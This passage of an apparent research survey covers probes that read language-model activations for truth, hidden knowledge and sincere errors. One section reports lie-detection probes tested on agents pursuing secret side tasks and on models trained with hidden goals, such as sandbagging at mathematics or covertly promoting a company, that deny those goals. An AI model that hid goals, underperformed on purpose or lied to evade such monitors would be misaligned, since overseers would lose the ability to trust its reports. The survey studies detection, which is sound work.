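| Companies | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | 43–56% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the negated sentences, so an accuracy of 37% means that the probes were wrong more often than chance. This would happen if they responded to something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as which words belong together. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on affirmative versions of the facts they would test, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

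CCS did no better on the same model. On pairs of simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score because the method picks the better of two labellings. Its loss was still close to zero. In one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it. Those outputs are perfectly consistent and confident, but they are unrelated to whether the sentences are true. Subtracting the averages should have removed the difference between sentences with and without "not", but it didn't.

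Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe trained on labels will use whatever in the activations helps predict those labels. They compare it to a forecaster whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The forecaster does well by reversing every tip, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions but are the opposite of what he believes. Similarly, if a model makes mistakes in a regular pattern, a probe could learn to reverse them. The probe would then correctly label the statements the model is sincerely wrong about, and an investigator might conclude that the model knew the truth.

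Training a probe without labels, as CCS does, avoids this problem but creates another. Any property that a statement has and its negation lacks will satisfy a consistency test. For example, the probability that a sentence is true *and commonly believed*, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals 1. CCS can't measure doubt either. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a claim. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe to overstate the model's confidence. Finding errors by looking for low internal confidence would require a different method.

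Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has a consistency term of [h − h]² = 0. One of its two outputs is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 as well. Whether training finds knowledge or something else depends on which property stands out most in the activations.

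Their experiments showed that CCS probes often pick up features other than truth. They asked DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting point, perfectly separated the prompts by their last word instead. They then replaced the random word with a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without stating her opinion of any text. When the texts were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her view.

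The Alice result is harder to dismiss than the "Banana" one, which depends on a word that real prompts are unlikely to end with. Models learn from text by people with many different opinions, and to predict that text they have to keep track of who thinks what. A probe that finds what an imagined expert or an average person would think could be mistaken for a probe of the model's own beliefs on any question where that person is right. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix CCS with a more thorough normalisation. Farquhar and colleagues expected that more sophisticated methods would still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of the characters it simulates.

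### Truth directions in newer models

Some of these failures came from the models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, topic by topic, in eight of Meta's Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
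|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that a simple probe will find it when it exists. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on one topic dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had not created the direction by themselves. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, though, because a probe that ranks true statements above false ones 55% of the time would pass but be of little use to an investigator.

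A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but that between layers 4 and 10 they nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. High accuracy on the kind of statement a probe was trained on therefore doesn't show that it will work on closely related kinds. The choice of layer may also explain part of the disagreement between Levinstein and Herrmann, who took activations from roughly the last ninth of the model's layers, and Marks and Tegmark, who took theirs from about a third of the way through.

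Probe directions also agree less well on harder material. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared linear probes across seven datasets and found that their directions were largely at right angles. How well a probe transferred to another task depended on how similar the tasks were. These probes were meant to help users judge whether a model was producing correct information, which is a more varied task than classifying sentences about cities. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions are also sensitive to context, so a probe can classify the same claim differently depending on the surrounding text. An investigator would therefore need to check a probe on known answers in the same subject and format as the suspected error.

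It is less clear why a model develops a truth direction at all. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced one in a single-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. Ravfogel and colleagues found a matching pattern in full-sized language models. If truth directions generally arise this way, a model may represent a misconception repeated in textbooks and encyclopaedias as true, because it mostly appears among true sentences. That would make such sincere errors harder to find.

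### True, false and neither

A probe with only two outputs has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements on which the model has no view. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They also invented names to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The difference-of-means probe and two similar ones could abstain when uncertain, but still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false.

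Their own probe has three outputs, and it doesn't assume that the last word of a statement carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia". For each output, the method:

1. Fits a linear classifier to the activations of all the tokens in each statement.
2. Takes the statements of the relevant class (for instance, the true ones) and labels their tokens with the strongest signal as positive, unless they come before the claim is complete. All other tokens get a negative label.
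3. Fits a second classifier to all the tokens individually, using these new labels.

This produces separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", and a final step turns their scores into three probabilities. Across the 16 models, this probe worked better on new subjects than the others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models along the direction each probe found, and measured how much this shifted the probability of the right word compared with a random one. In standardised units, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for the difference-of-means probe. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on both.

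The third output helps to separate sincere error from ignorance. A model that wrongly places a real town in Congo might represent the claim as true, or it might never have come across the town, and a two-way probe can't distinguish these cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for assuming that human labels match the model's knowledge, but their third output removes only part of that problem, because a statement that the model is wrong about still enters the training data with a label opposite to how the model represents it.

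Dies, Maynard and colleagues measured how much a probe's classifications depend on its training labels in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Using the same 16 models and three subjects, they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one class of statement into the "true" group and retrained the probe on the same activations. The classes were statements with invented names, statements from fiction such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and random numbers in place of activations. The table gives the share of classifications that flipped.

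| Class newly labelled "true" | City locations | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Researchers can easily, by accident, do something similar to labelling nonsense as true when they label a correct statement about an obscure word "true". If the model has never seen the word, it may represent it much like an invented one. Dies and colleagues found that the activations for invented names lay close to those for real facts, while fiction formed a separate cluster. So a probe's verdict about where a city is would probably stay the same despite some careless labelling. But if its verdict about a word's meaning contradicts the model's answer, the training set could easily be the cause.

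### Statements the model gets wrong

Almost all of this evidence comes from statements on which the truth, common opinion and the model's own view coincide. These three come apart only on certain errors:

| Statement | A probe for truth | A probe for popularity | A probe for the model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that people and the model accept | True | True | True |
| A popular misconception that the model rejects | False | True | False |
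| A popular misconception that the model accepts | False | True | True |
| An error peculiar to the model | False | False | True |

Only the last row isolates belief. The errors in that row are hard to collect, although researchers can produce them by training a false claim into a model. Few studies separate two of the columns, and no published study appears to separate all three. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards the questions that a model gets wrong, which removes the last two rows before the test.

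Probes can partly separate the correct answer from the answer that the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained only on honest contexts can't tell them apart, because the two answers always match in those contexts. In a game with honest and deceptive rounds, such probes followed the truth in the middle layers and reversed in later ones. The paper recommends training on both kinds of round where labelled examples of deception exist. This works because the experimenters can be sure that the model has the right answer, but a model that is sincerely wrong doesn't have it.

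Popularity is harder to isolate. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in some past era believed with falsehoods they did not. A probe that separates these two groups is almost at right angles to the truth probe, which suggests that a model can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". However, these are mostly cases from the second row of the table. Modern models have been trained on plenty of text explaining that the old beliefs were wrong, and no such text exists for a mistake that everyone still makes.

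*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. One of its datasets is TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For each model, the study keeps the half of the items on which the model is most confident, measured by how far its probability of answering "yes" is from 0.5. On TruthfulQA, 39% of those confident answers were wrong. In every model, the probes ranked the items by truth better than the model's own confidence did. The median gain in AUROC was 0.18 for one way of building the probe and 0.30 for the other.

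This large gain on the material that matters most here has two possible explanations. The models may represent some popular misconceptions as false and repeat them anyway, in which case those errors were not sincere. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation for arithmetic, where probes could often recover the right result after the model had given a wrong one. Alternatively, because the probes learn from labels, they may have found some mark of a typical misconception that predicts the label without reflecting the model's own view. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers evidence against this second explanation, since it found that probes trained on outside statements seemed to follow a model's belief in its own answers more than their correctness.

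An AUROC also doesn't show how many of the wrong answers the probe classified as true, which an investigator would want to know. Bao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for trivia questions. They drew 20 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of them were correct. Their probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. So out of every 100 answers, about 45 were wrong, and the probe classified about 29 of those, or nearly two thirds, as true. Some of those 29 may be sincere errors. The rest would be answers that the model represented as false, or did not represent as either true or false, and that the probe misread.

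## Wrong answers sorted by what the model represents

A model's activations can help show whether its wrong answer was a sincere error. If they represented the right answer as true, the error was not sincere. Otherwise, the model may have held a false belief, or it may have had no view and guessed.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared two ways of getting an answer out of a language model. They queried the model, which means asking it a question and comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations for questions paired with right and wrong answers. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". (Sting sang in a band called the Police.)

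Earlier researchers had likened such disagreements to lying. Liu and colleagues instead sort them by how confident the model and the probe are:

- "Deception": the model confidently gives the wrong answer and the probe confidently picks the right one.
- Confabulation: the model confidently gives the wrong answer, but the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity: the probe is more accurate on some questions, and the model's own answers are more accurate on others.

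Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the Sting question. If the probe gives "no" 0.95, the case counts as "deception". If the probe gives "no" only 0.55, it counts as confabulation. The probe still favors the correct answer, but the activations reflect something closer to doubt than to knowledge. Even a case of "deception" need not be a lie, since Liu and colleagues treat confident disagreement as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

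They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are very weak by current standards. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J. The last column is for a weighted average of the two methods, λ times the probe's probability plus (1 − λ) times the model's, with λ chosen on separate questions.

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
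| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model and the probe rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance of being correct were right about 70% of the time. On SciQ, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so each used information the other missed.

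Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model's answers on CREAK were barely better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would substantially change the pattern. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without seeing any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on both SciQ and CREAK. A probe can therefore be more accurate than a model's answers because of the probe's training, even if the model withheld nothing.

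Sincere errors fall outside all three classes, because the probe and the answer agree.

### Error signals at the answer

Probes can detect a model's mistakes much better if they read the tokens that state the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to predict whether free-form answers from four Mistral and Llama models were correct. Earlier probes had usually read the last token of the question or of the full answer. The paper's probes did best when they read the part that determines whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..."

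For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer itself raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The best method that used only the model's output probabilities reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics.

Orgad and colleagues also found a strong signal at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A probe there reached 0.76 on trivia. Since there was no answer yet, the probe was probably predicting whether the model could answer the question. This could help an investigator decide what to check, but it doesn't show what the model believes.

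The probes also worked on new tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that needed different skills, such as judging the sentiment of a review, they did no better than methods based on output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. A probe that detects mistakes about capital cities may therefore miss mistakes in reasoning.

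The researchers also sampled repeated answers to each question, which separated errors the model makes every time from errors it makes occasionally among many others. Probes could predict from the activations which kind of error the model would make. In some cases the activations favoured the right answer even though the model kept giving the same wrong one, so a consistent error isn't necessarily sincere.

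### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A probe may detect that an answer is wrong without the model having a better one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore test whether a model can rank the right answer to a question above the wrong ones. For a question q, they define the model's knowledge as

K = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

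Each pair consists of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. S is a method of scoring answers using the model. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher K than every external score.

One example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Google's Gemma-2-9B scored six answers.

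| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Ranking them by the probe's score puts both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

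A K of 1 means only that the probe scored the right answer above the alternatives, which doesn't establish that the model represents that answer as true. In this example, the probe's highest score was 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have classified all six answers as false.

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, adding the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model answered correctly, so that the labels would match what the model represented. The internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was true, so models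 could often recognise answers they were unlikely to produce.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that some persistent errors are not sincere. But even with the correct answer on the list, the probe put a correct answer first on only 32% of questions, compared with 21% for the model's ordinary answers. On the other 68%, where a wrong answer scored highest, the model may have held a false belief on some questions and had no idea on others, and K can't distinguish the two.

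An earlier experiment trained models so that researchers could be more confident that the models represented the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob".

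Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice", where the correct answer is also the answer that the model will give. They then tested the probes on prompts containing "Bob", where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually kept following the correct answer. The researchers measured success by

share of the gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

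where A is the probe's AUROC for the truth on Bob's prompts. The ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained to predict Bob's wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When it had trained only on easy questions and faced hard ones, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUROC of just under 0.8.

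They also tried flagging Bob's errors without any examples of them. They recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Bob's errors are systematic, but they come from a model that also learned the right answers. If a model had learned only Bob's sums, the probe would have no right answers to recover, and the errors would be part of the model's normal pattern.

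### Detecting knowing falsehoods

Studies of deliberate falsehoods need some way to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool that the model has just used.
- The model makes the statement when it has no reason to do otherwise, but contradicts it under some pressure or incentive.
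- The model did well in training that required it to absorb the statement as true.

None of these relies on reading activations, so they are an independent standard for testing probes. They can still be wrong about individual cases, such as when the model misunderstood the tool's output.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts in which the conversation or common knowledge settles whether the assistant is knowingly saying something false. In many, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. Some probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. To test a probe, the researchers often added a follow-up question and compared its scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

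They first tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task the user had not asked for. The best probes detected steps towards the side task with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The strongest monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976.

Three further tests used falsehoods that nobody could identify as lies from the transcript alone, because the same words could be honest from one model and a lie from another.

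| Test | Basis for labelling an answer false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hint makes the model change its answer to a multiple-choice question | The model gave a different answer in ten out of ten runs without the hint | Best probe near the maximum on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more |
| Models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions | Another AI model judged the answer to be false | AUROC of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model |
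| Fine-tuned models deny having a hidden goal | Researchers had trained the goal into the model | AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on five of eight models, and 0.63 to 0.83 on the rest |

If a model chooses the same wrong answer ten times, the multiple-choice test treats that answer as the model's belief and counts repeating it as honest. In the political test, the judge decided whether statements were false, not whether the model believed they were false. The high AUROC suggests that the models represented many of these statements as false, but the labels don't establish this.

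The hidden-goal results are better than those of Cooney, who supplied seven of the eight models and had found probes ineffective on them. But asking the model whether it had responded truthfully worked about as well as the probe. Using the model's relative probabilities of admitting and denying the falsehood as the score gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Two failures in the hidden-goal test are especially relevant to sincere error. One model learned to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to behave normally with free users, and it denied this goal to both groups. With its threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" it has no such goal.

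The probe also had an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this model may not have believed it had that goal. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If this interpretation is right, the model's earlier denials were false but sincere, and the probe was correct not to flag them as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief.

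### Wrong and certain

Looking for low confidence will miss some sincere errors, because models can be certain and wrong even on questions they can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed this using prompts written in the voice of a child or of students preparing for a test. A question that produced a confident error under one prompt was much more likely than chance to produce one under the other.

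Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated this with more natural prompts and sorted errors by both knowledge and certainty. To count as a confident error despite knowledge, a case has to pass three checks:

1. The model knows the answer. The researchers ask the question six times, once with randomness switched off and five times with it on, and the model has to be right every time.
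2. The model gives a wrong answer when the same question comes with a different, natural prompt, such as a request for help.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

They choose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They measure certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

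Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the first two checks. It consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt also told it to be truthful and accurate. Across models and prompts, a model that had answered a question correctly six times got it wrong on the new prompt about 4% to 14% of the time. In 9% to 43% of those errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold.

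Simhi and colleagues tested whether this method separates missing knowledge from unused knowledge by steering the models towards the average activations of correct answers. Steering can't add a fact that the model never learned, so it should mainly help when the model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions that the model could answer, and 5% to 7% on questions that it had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction, but steering left most errors uncorrected even when the model could answer the question, so a failed attempt at steering doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

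Methods that use a model's output certainty to decide whether it should decline to answer missed a much larger share of these confident errors than of errors in general. Probes used for the same purpose did almost as well on the confident errors as on errors in general. The activations can therefore show a problem that the output probabilities don't, at least when the model has the right answer internally.

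Sincere errors belong to a different group. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues exclude cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer that it takes to be true, and leave them for future work. *HACK* classifies confident errors made without knowing the answer as "uninformed guesses", which include both memorised falsehoods and confident inventions. The excluded group is large. On a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 15,829 correctly in all six attempts and 7,356 in none. With natural prompts, it got about 825 (5%) of the first group wrong. About nine in ten of the wrong answers across these two groups were therefore on questions where the model showed no sign of knowing the answer.

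### Errors that survive rephrasing

Failing six times under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the answer, since another wording might produce it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test this more thoroughly. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and several levels of randomness, and then sort the questions that the model originally got wrong:

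- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets the right answer, but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one.
- Confabulation: every version gets a wrong answer with no expression of uncertainty.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah. "Confabulation" here has a different meaning from the one Liu and colleagues gave it, because the classification doesn't involve a probe.

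The share of errors in each class depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to answer "I don't know." These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using ten paraphrases. Kim and colleagues found that about ten were enough to give stable labels.

| Class | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
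| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When the instructions allowed the model to admit uncertainty, it did so in most of the cases that had looked like confabulation. This suggests that most persistent errors on these questions are guesses the model makes because it has to answer. The remaining 4% are more likely to be sincere and systematic errors, although some may still be guesses.

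This remaining group is also hard to detect. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of these errors, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, though this varied widely between detectors. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read uncertainty from internal states did best on confabulations, while those that look for it in the model's words did worst, because confabulations are worded without any.

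The 62% figure overstates how often the models knew better. One right answer is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion, and it could be a lucky guess. The median share of paraphrases that produced a right answer was only 13% for Llama and 17% for Gemma. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six in *HACK*, so most of these questions would fail their test of knowledge. Kim and colleagues say that their labels depend on which versions of the question they tried. Trying more versions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not the reverse.

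### Errors that look like recall

If a model has no better answer available, its activations may still show that it is guessing. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whether they do depends on how the model arrived at the wrong answer. A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a learned association, because the training text often mentions the two together. In the paper's example, the same association gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

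When a model recalls a fact correctly, its early layers collect information about the subject at the position of its name. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, then carries it to the end of the prompt, where later layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. On 12,293 prompts, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

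They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

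Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. In the later layers, activations for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Training LLaMA to decline questions gave a similar result. After training on questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

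Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. This could also explain the signal that Orgad and colleagues found before the model had begun its answer. At that point, a probe could already detect whether the model recognises the name in the question.

The errors that probes miss are more common on familiar subjects. For subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated, the kind that is hard to detect. For the least-viewed subjects, the figures were 1% and 94%. An investigator who gets good results from a probe on obscure names could easily overestimate how well it will work on famous ones.

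An associated error isn't necessarily sincere, because the model might also represent the right answer. Cheang and colleagues didn't test for this. LLaMA might output "Chicago" because of the association while still representing "Obama was born in Honolulu" as true. In the Volvo example, the name "B58" probably drew Gemma towards BMW in a similar way, yet its activations favoured Volvo. The associated group probably contains both sincere errors and errors where the model represents the right answer. That mixture might explain why some detectors did better than chance on the group, but nobody has separated the two kinds to check. Cheang and colleagues also used only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

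### Which wrong answers activations can flag

| Kind of wrong answer | What distinguishes it internally | Evidence that probes can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The model represents the statement as false | Strong, with AUROCs above 0.9 in most tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Error despite hidden knowledge | The activations favour the right answer | Good on some tasks, but probes carry over poorly between skills |
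| Guess about an unfamiliar subject | The model recalls little about the subject | Strong for simple facts, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 for LLaMA |
| Error from a learned association | Little, because it resembles correct recall | Weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for LLaMA |
| Sincere error | No known general sign | No direct test among these studies |

None of these studies isolates sincere error, so none shows that activations can flag it. The closest categories are associated errors, studied by Cheang and colleagues, and persistent confabulations, studied by Kim and colleagues. Existing detectors do poorly on both.

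A probe might still detect false beliefs that the model holds with some doubt or on very little information. Confident false beliefs about familiar subjects would be the hardest to detect. If a probe trained to detect errors flagged one of these, an investigator would have to check whether the model's activations favoured the right answer. If they did, the error may not have been sincere.

If no probe flags an answer on a well-known subject, the answer is less likely to be a knowing falsehood or a guess about an unfamiliar name. It could be correct or sincerely wrong.

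## Experiments in which the false belief is known in advance

To score a detector of sincere errors, researchers need false claims that they have good reason to think a model represents as true. Ordinary wrong answers are unsuitable because nobody knows which ones are sincere. Some researchers train a model on a world so small that they know every fact about it, such as a board game or the streets of one city, and look for places where the model's version differs from the real one. Others choose a false claim and train it into a language model or put it in the prompt. If the model accepts the claim, the researchers know both the truth and the model's belief, so they can check whether a probe identifies the belief correctly and whether anything in the activations marks it as false.

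### Board games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. A version trained on randomly generated legal games made illegal top predictions only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on championship games made them 5.17% of the time. Memorised games can't explain these results. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and tested the model on games that began that way, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

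Probes can test whether such a model keeps track of the board. The researcher replays each game to label each square black, white or empty, and trains probes to predict these labels from the model's activations. On a new game, the probes' predictions for all 64 squares give the board as the model represents it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that this works for both Othello and chess models. They add that researchers have changed a model's next move by editing the board in its activations, which is evidence that the model uses this representation. But the labels have to suit the model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that probes give different results if the labels describe discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

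Suppose a probe shows that the model represents a white disc on a square where the real disc is black, and the model then makes a move that would be legal only if the disc were white. The false belief would explain the illegal move. Showing that this happens in general would require checking whether errors in the recovered board predict illegal moves, and no published study appears to have done so. The nearest evidence suggests that they would predict illegal moves only weakly. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello model to write out the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, the legal moves on it often matched those on the real board. The model seems to have kept enough information about the board to determine its legal next moves. But these boards came from the model's output, so the fine-tuning may have caused some of the mistakes.

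Cao and colleagues looked for signs of illegal moves directly. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell apart moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

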